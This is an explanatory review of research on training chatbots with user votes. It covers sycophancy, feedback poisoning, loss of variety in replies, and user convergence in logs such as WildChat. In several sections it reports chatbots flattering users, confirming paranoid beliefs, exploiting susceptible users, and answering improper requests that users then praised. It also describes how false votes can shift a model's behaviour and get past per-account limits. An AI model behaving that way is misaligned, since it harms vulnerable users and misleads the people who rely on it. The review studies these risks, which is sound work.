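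In other tasks, small choices in the simulation can change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examines simulated users in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The simulated users were too polite, and asking them to say "please" and "thank you" less often moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category. However, the overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%.

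In the therapy and advice settings, the simulated users in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that asked them a question, whereas people on Meta's apps seldom rewarded clarifying questions. Asking a question is one harmless way to win approval. If real users reward it less, a chatbot trained on their feedback could be more likely to learn harmful ways than one trained on simulated users. But real users may also object to harmful advice more often, which would have the opposite effect.

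### What honest users reward

Records of real conversations show that some people approve of harmful replies, but not how many. In the two chat collections that Liu and colleagues searched, the messages leading to praised replies were slightly more toxic than messages picked at random. In the examples they read, users praised the chatbot for answering improper requests it should have refused. In the collection where people mainly try out and compare models, many used praise to coax a chatbot into breaking its rules. A company that rewards all praised replies would therefore train its chatbot on some that break the rules.

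Praise is also hard to identify reliably. When Liu and colleagues had a language model sort every later user message into approval, disapproval or neither, it agreed with human labels only 55% of the time. Training directly on the detected approval and disapproval clearly improved one model's answers to short test questions but left another's almost unchanged, and it lowered the second model's scores on harder questions. Collecting feedback through buttons instead of written comments would avoid the sorting errors, but people would still sometimes approve of things they shouldn't.

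Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, has studied votes from real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received thumbs-ups more often than average. A chatbot confirming a user's belief in a plot against them is one example of a severe risk. The comparison doesn't show what the same people would have thought of a more careful reply, and people who bring such topics to a chatbot may give thumbs-ups more readily anyway.

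Sharma and colleagues also analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300, well below 2%, showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. A vulnerable person also won't necessarily reward bad advice. But conversations with a moderate or severe risk made up about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Companion platforms host mostly personal conversations, so their votes probably include more approval of bad advice by vulnerable users than a general assistant's do.

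### False votes and the protection of large numbers

Everyone in these records may have voted honestly, but people can also vote to change what a chatbot tells others. Hillel and colleagues used one user's ordinary feedback to shift a model's behaviour for everyone. Their models were small, with seven billion parameters, and in the main test 200 of the 2,000 training examples were false votes. The same number of false votes would have been 0.02% of the million examples in Meta's heart experiment.

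Companies have generally assumed that pooling many people's votes keeps any one voter from having much influence. Filters like Meta's add some protection, since a false vote has no effect if the company discards the conversation. But Hillel and colleagues cite research on poisoned training data in which the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. If that also holds for votes, a larger pool protects a chatbot less than the small share of false votes would suggest. Pooling should also work less well on subjects that few other people vote on. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a large live platform, so the laboratory result shows that the method has a weakness but not how exposed any particular company is.

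Some theory suggests that protecting minorities can make this weakness worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses two training methods designed for people with differing preferences, and finds that people can gain by misreporting what they want under both. One method tries to serve the least satisfied person as well as possible. For the other, the paper proves that a single dishonest person can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad, using an extreme case in which this person exaggerates a preference about something that nobody else cares about. People can't exaggerate like this with a thumbs-up, because every tap counts the same, unless one person can tap many times.

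### Limiting and screening votes

The obvious remedy is to limit how much each account counts. Suppose that 1,000 honest users vote once each, 600 for style A and 400 for style B, and that someone creates false accounts that each vote ten times for B. The share of votes for B would be:

| False accounts | Every vote counts | One vote per account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 60% | 43% |
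| 250 | 83% | 52% |

The limit stops the smaller campaign but not the larger one, so its value depends on how hard it is to create accounts. It also prevents honest users who vote often from outvoting everyone else.

Companies can also give less weight to suspicious accounts, as Meta planned to do for an early public chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) divides users into "helpers" and "trolls" and recommends judging them by their whole record rather than message by message. Errors in judging single messages tend to cancel out over many. If a detector flags 70% of a troll's messages and wrongly flags 30% of a helper's, judging each message alone is wrong 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, excluding users with at least ten flags in 20 messages would catch 98% of trolls and wrongly exclude fewer than 5% of helpers.

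On a benchmark in which trolls supplied half the data, methods that judged whole users greatly reduced errors compared with ordinary training, and they did little damage when there were no trolls. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) found that such a method also identified trolls' messages better in conversations from a deployed chatbot. That second test involved unsafe messages rather than dishonest votes, which are harder to spot because a false thumbs-up looks exactly like a real one. New accounts are also hard to judge because they have no record.

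A company could instead distrust accounts whose votes often disagree with everyone else's, but this would also penalise honest people with unusual tastes. In the 60/40 example, every supporter of B disagrees with the majority. Screening out their votes would speed up the predicted convergence.

None of these measures would have stopped the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed. Unlike trolls, the susceptible users sincerely approved of replies that were bad for them, and they didn't need to vote more often than anyone else. A company would therefore have to judge the replies themselves, but in the booking and advice settings, even a filter built to do that missed much of the harm.

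## Measurements of how alike chatbot replies are

Chai and Meta did not publish measurements of how varied their chatbots' replies were, but other researchers have compared replies from dozens of models and found a good deal of similarity. How serious this is depends on the comparison they choose, and user approval is only one of several possible causes.

### Turning replies into a similarity score

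Researchers measure sameness by sending a model the same open question many times. The answers vary because a chatbot picks each word partly at random. A program called an embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score for two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

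Two numbers per vector are enough to show the method. Suppose three replies to "Write a metaphor about time" get these vectors:

- "Time is a river": (4, 3)
- "Time is a stream that never stops": (3, 4)
- "Time is a thief": (0, 5)

Each vector has length 5. The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/25 = 0.96 for the river and the stream, 0.60 for the river and the thief, and 0.80 for the stream and the thief. The average over the three pairs is 0.79. With 50 replies, the average covers 1,225 pairs. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a graded version of the chance that two random replies differ.

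The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them for the main tests, in which 25 models each answered every question 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8.

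Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. For each question, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers, took the 50 that were most alike, and counted the models that had written them. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had a distinct way of answering.

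### Rivers, weavers and thieves

In the paper's most striking example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested that description on 750 new answers from 15 models and on 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to.

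Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the shared ones. Weavers appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, and were not the second most common image in either set. Many rarer comparisons made up the rest, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the corrected one hardly suggests more variety, because a single metaphor dominates even more than the original paper suggested. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers on other topics should be more varied. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify and that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

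An average similarity score can't show this pattern of one favourite and many rare alternatives. Suppose that two answers score 0.85 if they share a metaphor and 0.70 if they don't. If 80% of answers use the river and 20% use the thief, two random answers share a metaphor 68% of the time, and the average score is about 0.80. A set in which every answer uses the river, but with slightly more varied wording, could have the same average. The difference matters for restoring variety because a rare metaphor is easier to bring back than one the model never produces.

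### The choice of baseline

A score of 0.8 seems high partly because Jiang and colleagues compared it with scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. But an answer about iPhone cases and one about oxygen share no topic or vocabulary, so any sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, using pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same question, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a program grouped the answers by their vectors.

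| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, grouped by vectors | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs from one model in the original study | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Against the stricter baseline, much of the apparent sameness disappears, but pairs above 0.8 are still two to three times as common as they would be if every pair expressed different ideas. The count of eight models is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, in which 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

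The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because it uses only chatbot answers. If all chatbots write in a similar style, that style raises the similarity score even for answers with different ideas, and comparisons with the baseline understate how alike the answers are. Only human answers to the same questions can show whether this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowdworkers but stopped because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

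Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used an existing collection of prompts and volunteers' answers to them. They had 23 open models answer 390 of the prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each.

| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between two models and two people, where the gap is 0.09. That is far smaller than the gap of about 0.7 between answers to the same question and answers to unrelated ones, but the models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages; in Basque, people's answers were more alike. The first row is more relevant to a chatbot that serves everybody, because its users all get answers from the same model, whereas people who ask their friends get answers from different people.

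Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were roughly four times as long. Davey and colleagues checked whether length mattered by cutting every answer to 500 characters. The gap between one model and different people hardly changed, either with another embedding model or with a count of shared four-character sequences. They also found that very small models can appear varied in languages they handle badly, because their gibberish differs from one answer to the next.

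A reader who sees only one long chatbot answer may not notice how similar it is to others. *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a 2026 study, compared human and chatbot survey answers about how drone operators should handle people's data. The chatbot answers typically mentioned four themes and the human answers one, yet the chatbot answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the human answers. When every answer covers most of the obvious points, the answers differ less from one another. These scores can't be compared with the much higher ones from Davey and colleagues, because the two studies used different embedding models and questions.

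### How much preference tuning contributes

Users' votes on one company's chatbot directly change only that chatbot. Votes could make different companies' chatbots more alike if users everywhere approve of the same things, but there are simpler explanations for the similarity. The models have learned from much of the same text, and writers have compared time to a river for thousands of years. Companies also train models on answers written by other companies' models. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause.

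Researchers can separate the causes by measuring the same model before and after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every intermediate version. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from the versions with seven billion parameters, on tasks from mathematics to story writing.

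Training begins with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The engineers first train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning), then train it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning). Finally, they reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths problems. One branch of the family, Think, writes out its reasoning before answering, and another, Instruct, answers directly. The table shows how much variety in meaning remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

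| Branch | After imitation | After preference tuning | After rewards for checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In Instruct, preference tuning accounted for 23 of the 66 percentage points lost, or about a third. In Think, it removed only four points, probably because so little was left to remove after imitation. The share due to preference tuning depends on the training that came before it, so no single figure will hold for all chatbots.

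Imitation reduced variety more in both branches. Think learned from the answers of just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers built Instruct from Think's first stage but trained it on examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. Instruct recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Learning from other models can therefore make a chatbot's answers both less varied and more like those of the models it learned from. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

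Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo trained directly from the base model with rewards for checkable answers. These versions kept 93% of the variety on average, which suggests that tuning on a reward does not by itself make answers uniform. Karouzos and colleagues cite Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023), who found that tuning on human feedback reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts.

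As far as the paper describes them, none of the Olmo preferences came from users voting in an app, and a GPT model judged some of the pairs. The results show that preference tuning can remove a lot of variety, but users' votes may contain more disagreement than a language model's judgements, or favour different things.

Part of the loss of variety was an improvement, because wrong answers often differ from one another and the models gave fewer of them. On a programming test, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers counted just the correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained, so most of that loss came from good answers becoming more alike. For stories, Think and Instruct both lost 63% of their variety but beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons judged by a language model. An individual reader gets a better story, and the loss of variety is visible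 only when many stories are compared.

The narrowing was also hard to see in word choice, because Think's stories used a far more varied vocabulary than the base model's even as their meanings became more alike. A count of stock phrases like Meta's could miss this change completely.

Davey and colleagues found another pattern that preference tuning alone would not predict. The better a model translated into a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, relative to people's answers. Neither a language's grammar nor the amount of text available in it reliably predicted this gap. More skilled models may give less varied answers because they make fewer mistakes, or developers may tune their models most heavily in the languages they care most about. The study was observational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

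### Raters' liking for typical text

Preference tuning could reduce variety even if users shared no taste for a particular style. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators tend to prefer answers that a base model gives a high probability, even among equally correct answers. Such answers resemble what people usually write, and people may like them because familiar phrasing is easier to read.

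A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a model gives the river metaphor 60% of the time, the thief 30% and the weaver 10%, and that all three are equally good and raters agree that they are. If raters still add a bonus proportional to the logarithm of each probability, the tuning formula raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1. When the size of the bonus equals β, that power is 2, and the proportions change from 6 : 3 : 1 to 36 : 9 : 1. The river then appears 78% of the time, the thief 20% and the weaver 2%, and the chance that two random answers differ falls from 54% to 35%.

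Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the preference for familiar answers, because a reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would reproduce it. But the finding is about annotators, who judge many answers in a row as a task. The effect could be weaker among users, since someone who has talked to the same companion for months may be tired of its typical replies and reward a surprising one. It could also be stronger, since users who rate a reply with a quick tap have little time to appreciate something unusual.

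Reward models may score answers differently even when raters consider them about equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. Part of that drop is expected, because small errors matter more when the differences to predict are small. Tuning still acts on these errors, so the chatbot learns to favor some answers over others that people like about equally, and its replies become less varied than if those answers had been scored as ties.

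### Getting variety back

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the models less repetitive without retraining them. They used min-p sampling, which excludes unlikely words according to how confident the model is, and raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often. The answers remained similar, and the researchers concluded that developers need to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human evaluations had never shown min-p sampling to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

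The researchers instead tried rewording the request for a metaphor. On 12 topics, all five rewordings raised variety on most measures. One of the most effective was to tell the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers whose idea a language model could identify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and the share of answers with no identifiable idea rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of the new variety may have come from metaphors that were hard to understand, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were any good.

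Companion apps give each character its own instructions, which should make replies differ for the same reason. If all the characters share a model or a filter that picks their replies, that makes the replies more alike. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher could send one message to many characters and compare their answers with repeated answers from a single character. The studies by Jiang, Schaeffer, Davey and Karouzos and their colleagues did not test companion apps.

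Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues proposed, asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a program asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, then draws one joke according to those probabilities. The stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for a list of all the answers. When allowed up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for a list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

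Extra variety also may not match the variety among people. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), researchers asked models for several different answers to questions that human writers had debated. Even then, only 45% of the main arguments from a GPT model were unique, compared with 65% of the human ones. A Gemini model reached 82%, but it covered only about 55% of the groups of arguments that people had made. Many of the models' other arguments matched nothing the human writers had said.

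Prompts help only when someone uses them, and most people who ask for a metaphor don't ask for an unusual one. A company can add such instructions without users seeing them, but it has to change the training to recover ideas that training has nearly eliminated. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to do so, including DivPO, which keeps rare answers that are also of high quality, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

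Either method would be harder to apply to user votes than to annotators' ratings. Hearts on Meta AI are so scarce that a style used in a thousand replies would typically get one or none, too few to show whether users disliked it.

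## Records of real conversations and what they show about convergence

A chatbot can give everyone similar answers without making its users more alike. To find out whether users converge, researchers need records of what people wrote to chatbots over months or years, and companies rarely release those records. Much of the public research therefore relies on WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share their chats.

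Qiu and colleagues' lock-in theorem describes how a chatbot and its users can lead each other into a shared error. They looked for a loss of variety in a version of WildChat with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these came from programs using the site as a free service.

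### Measuring the variety of what users bring up

A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", with separate lists for the user and the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues then arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree by meaning. Specific concepts sit at the ends of the branches, related ones share a branch, and all branches meet at the root. Most of the analysis concerns what they call value-laden concepts, the 2.5% that a second model picked out as most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

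Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely related two randomly chosen concepts are:

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch that contains both of the chosen concepts. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If every pair meets only at the root, T/B is always 1 and D is 1. If the smallest branch containing each pair always has 100 concepts, T/B is always 100 and D is 0.5. If users mention only one concept, D is 0.

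Repetition has a large effect on this measure. Suppose one concept makes up a tenth of all mentions and the rest have nothing in common. About 1% of random pairs then consist of the same concept twice, with T/B = 10,000, and this alone lowers D from 1 to about 0.5. A few programs that keep sending the same request could therefore make variety appear to fall sharply. When Qiu and colleagues put the suspected automated conversations back in, their results became stronger, so any that the filter missed may also have strengthened the results.

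Lineage diversity also doesn't measure opinions. Someone who defends abortion and someone who condemns it both contribute the concept "abortion", so a population that argued about only one subject would count as nearly uniform. A fall in D means people brought up a narrower range of subjects, but they may disagree about them as much as before.

### Trends and breaks at model updates

Over the year, the variety of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, variety fell for both models. They suggest users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

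They then tested whether the trend changed when a new version of a model replaced the old one. They fitted separate curves to the data before and after the switch and checked whether the slope changed abruptly on that date. The data allowed this for three updates, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the slope turned downward at all three. Results for the later GPT-3.5-turbo update were less consistent on other measures, and on one of them the slope turned upward.

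Variety can keep rising after a downward break. If it had been rising by two points a month and then rose by only one, the test would record such a break. This is how value-laden variety could increase over the year with GPT-3.5-turbo even though both of the model's updates coincided with downward breaks.

Qiu and colleagues also followed individual users in the most active 1%. They estimated how each additional update affected the variety of a user's concepts, allowing for the date, the user's language, conversation length and other differences. In the table, p is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if updates had no effect.

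| Measure of variety | Conversations or concepts included | Estimated effect of an update | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity | All | Negative | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity | Without suspected automated use | Negative | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity | Value-laden | Negative | 0.07 |
| Depth in the tree at which pairs meet | Value-laden | Negative | 0.98 |
| Spread across topics | Value-laden | Negative | 0.035 |
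| Difference in topics between conversations | Value-laden | Negative | 0.030 |

All six estimates are negative, but only the last two are significant at the usual 5% level. Both come from measures that ignore how topics are related, which the researchers therefore treat as secondary. Six independent samples would all give negative estimates by chance only one time in 64, but these estimates come from overlapping sets of conversations, so they would tend to have the same sign whatever the cause. A common correction for running six tests lowers the threshold to about 0.8%, and none of the six estimates meets it.

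### Other explanations for the breaks

Qiu and colleagues reason that most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt change on the date of an update suggests that the model caused it. But some of those influences are abrupt. For example, GPT-4 was missing from the site between July and November 2023, and school terms start and end on fixed dates. Two of the three updates introduced versions dated January 2024, so one event early that year could have contributed to both changes. The researchers say they aren't certain why variety dropped and call their evidence early-stage.

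The kind of work people did on the site also changed a great deal. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed a larger release of WildChat and found that requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of conversations between spring 2023 and late summer 2024. A person who wants a story brings up different concepts from one who wants a fact, so this shift could change the variety of concepts even if the chatbot had no influence on what people believe.

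WildChat is also a single, unusual site. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used the services on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. This difference matters for the feedback loop because OpenAI may never have trained on WildChat's conversations. Qiu and colleagues argue that this would not affect their analysis if people used WildChat much as they use OpenAI's models elsewhere, but the comparison with Copilot makes that less likely.

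The estimates for individuals are also less reliable because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address. A whole university can share one address, and one person can have several. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses with more than 161 conversations, since these probably came from shared networks. The most active 1% in the earlier analysis may include some shared addresses.

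Even if the updates did reduce variety, user approval might not be the reason. A new version may be trained on more recent text, refuse different requests or write longer answers, and any of these could change what people bring up. If approval were responsible, versions trained more heavily on votes should produce larger breaks, but nobody can check this without figures on how much each version learned from votes, which Qiu and colleagues did not have.

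### What newer logs add

No published study appears to have repeated the test for breaks on another log. Newer research shows how easily a trend across a whole population can be mistaken for a change in individuals. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users between April and September 2024 and found that behaviour across the whole service changed about three times as much as individuals' behaviour, mainly because newcomers used the chatbot differently from earlier users. If newcomers to WildChat talked about fewer subjects, variety on the site would fall even if nobody changed their habits. Only Qiu and colleagues' estimates for individuals account for this possibility, and those estimates provide the weakest support for their hypothesis.

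The two services also moved in opposite directions on a rough measure of variety. On Copilot, simple fact lookups, the most common type of request, fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, so users' purposes became less concentrated. On WildChat, text generation grew to more than half of all conversations. If chatbots generally made people's requests more alike, variety should have fallen on both services.

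The number of different purposes and subjects in individual Copilot users' conversations fell by roughly 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of the days they used the chatbot. Users may each have settled on different subjects, so this does not show that conversations became more alike across users.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found a similar pattern in how people phrase their requests. In the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, they separated each task from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". Regular users settled into two to four ways of asking within about five conversations, although they kept bringing new tasks. Early habits persisted; people who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

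Different users' wording did not become more alike as they gained experience. The average distance between two users' phrasing stayed at about 0.16, on a scale where 0 means identical, while the distance between one user's successive conversations was only 0.08 to 0.11. Zhu and colleagues compared users by their number of conversations, not by date, so they could have missed a change in the whole population from one year to the next.

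They also found that 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again. A new model can therefore change how people write almost immediately, before their approval has had time to change the model. But these users had chosen to switch, whereas the updates in Qiu and colleagues' test replaced one version of a model with another, and many users may not have noticed.

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary, and they more often left ChatGPT to infer what the user wanted. The largest change was 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić attribute the shift to users learning how much ChatGPT can work out, an explanation that doesn't depend on training it on user votes. The comparison does not show whether the later prompts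 were more like one another.

Users might also come to sound more like the chatbot during a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) tested this in WildChat conversations in eight languages by measuring how closely each speaker's word choice followed the other's from turn to turn. Only 10 of 32 tests found a significant trend, with some showing convergence and others divergence. Russian-speaking users and the models matched each other more closely as conversations continued, while in Portuguese both drifted apart. The paper cites another analysis, of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, in which users became more like the chatbot in their use of personal pronouns. That analysis compared each pair with random conversations instead of tracking changes from turn to turn, which may explain the different result.

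### Companion chats that users shared

These logs contain few conversations of the kind people have on companion platforms. Small talk accounted for only 2.4% of less active users' conversations on both Copilot and WildChat. In the data that Zhu and colleagues analysed, requests for emotional support differed more from a user's normal phrasing than any other type of request they examined, so the way people write to general assistants may be a poor guide to how they write to companions.

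The largest collection of companion chats studied so far comes from Reddit. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 on forums about Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps. An image-reading model transcribed the screenshots with about 90% accuracy. Another program scored every message for eight emotions, including joy, anger and sadness.

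The emotional tone of the chatbots' replies followed that of the users' messages, more strongly for pleasant moods than for hostile ones. When a user's message scored 0.5 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.17 higher on average. For anger, the increase was about 0.06. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than the users, and less anger and disgust.

One of the tests behind this finding shows very little. Chu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.46 between the emotions in a message and those in the reply, and they test whether this is greater than zero. But emotion scores can't be negative, so neither can the similarity, and even unrelated messages would usually score above zero. A better test compared how emotions developed in the user's messages and in the chatbot's. They were significantly closer in real conversations than in randomly matched pairs of users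 and chatbots.

Users can also mirror the chatbot, but in these conversations the user was more often the first to strongly express seven of the eight emotions. Half of the conversations had five turns or fewer, so they reveal little about whether a person's mood comes to match a companion chatbot's over weeks.

Selection is the most serious problem. People choose which chats to post, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the screenshots over-represent extreme and sensational exchanges. More than a quarter of the conversations included a message that an automatic filter scored as extremely harmful, but this share is not a reliable estimate for companion apps in general. Selection could also bias the estimate of mirroring upward, if users post replies that matched their mood surprisingly well, or downward, if they post replies that missed it completely.

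Because users chose what to post, the collection is also unsuitable for tracking variety over time. If a joke becomes popular on a forum, people post similar screenshots, and conversations seem to converge even if the apps haven't changed. The emotions expressed by users and chatbots in the collection rose and fell together over nearly two years, but a change in what people liked to share could produce the same pattern.

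### Paranoia in a simulated pair

Mirroring can become a loop if the user responds to what the chatbot echoes back. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Technological folie à deux*, with GPT-4o-mini playing both user and chatbot. (*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) The simulated user wondered whether colleagues had left them out of a lunch on purpose. The researchers used instructions to vary how paranoid the user was at the start and to give the chatbot one of six styles of response, from asking curious questions to reinforcing paranoia.

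The researchers ran 300 conversations of ten turns each and had another copy of the model rate the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in the user's messages and in the chatbot's replies influenced each other. After allowing for how paranoid each side's earlier messages were, the coefficient was 0.45 from the user's message to the chatbot's next reply and 0.37 from the chatbot's reply to the user's next message.

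Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.17, the fraction of an increase in the user's paranoia that returns to the user through the chatbot's reply. Feedback of that size would soon fade on its own, but whether paranoia keeps growing also depends on how much each speaker carries over from their own earlier messages. The two coefficients therefore show mutual influence, but they don't establish that paranoia would escalate without limit.

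The simulation is better evidence about GPT-4o-mini than about people, as Dohnány and colleagues accept. Some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia, and the "user" was a language model that may adapt to its partner more readily than a person would. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in psychiatric patients in Britain, but they note that cause is hard to infer from such cases.

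This feedback loop involved no votes or retraining, so it stayed within one conversation. Other people's votes could strengthen it, however, if they make the shared chatbot more sycophantic towards a paranoid user.

### How mirroring and pooling can both happen

A chatbot that mirrors its users says different things to different people, while training on approval pooled across users can make its manner more uniform. Both can happen at once, as when a chatbot flatters people with opposite opinions.

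The Reddit conversations show how this can work with emotions. The estimates for joy imply that a reply's joy equals a fixed level, the same for all users, plus a third of the joy in the user's message. If two users' messages differ by 0.6, the replies differ by only 0.2 on average. The replies still vary with the user's joy, but they are more alike emotionally than the messages they answer. The true fraction may be higher than a third, because errors in scoring the users' messages make the link look weaker than it is.

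Pooled approval could change either part of this rule. If users reward cheerfulness, as they did with hearts on Meta AI, training raises the common level. Everyone gets a more cheerful reply, but the difference between the two users' replies stays at 0.2. If users reward replies that match their mood, training raises the fraction instead. At two thirds, the difference grows to 0.4, and replies vary more in emotion because the chatbot has learned to match everyone's mood more closely. Chu and colleagues did not compare versions of an app trained with and without votes, so their data can't show whether either change took place.

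Researchers who measure only the overall similarity of replies could miss both effects, because more varied content can hide a more uniform manner. They would have to score content and manner separately, and could do so by adapting Zhu and colleagues' method of separating a user's task from the wording around it. For chatbot replies, they could remove whatever a reply takes from the user's message and compare what remains, such as the praise, the reassurance and the question at the end.

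### The comparison that would decide it

Qiu and colleagues argue that companies with their own chatbots are in the best position to test the feedback loop, because they can assign users at random and follow them for a long time. The most useful data would be logs from before and after an update trained on votes, with some users kept on a version that was not trained on those votes. Suppose the lineage diversity of users' messages fell from 0.60 to 0.55 among users who got the update and from 0.60 to 0.57 among those who did not. News events and growing familiarity with chatbots affect both groups, so the update would account for only 0.02 of the 0.05 fall.

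The company would have to train both versions on the same new data but leave the votes out of one. Keeping the second group on the old model would not isolate the effect of the votes, because an update usually combines several changes, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. Ideally, the company would train several versions of each kind, since two models trained the same way can differ by chance.

One update would test only one round of the feedback loop. To test later rounds, the company would train the first group's next version on that group's votes and repeat this several times. The group held back would get new versions at the same time, trained without any votes. Both groups should include newcomers and people who never vote, to test whether other people's approval changes the replies they get.

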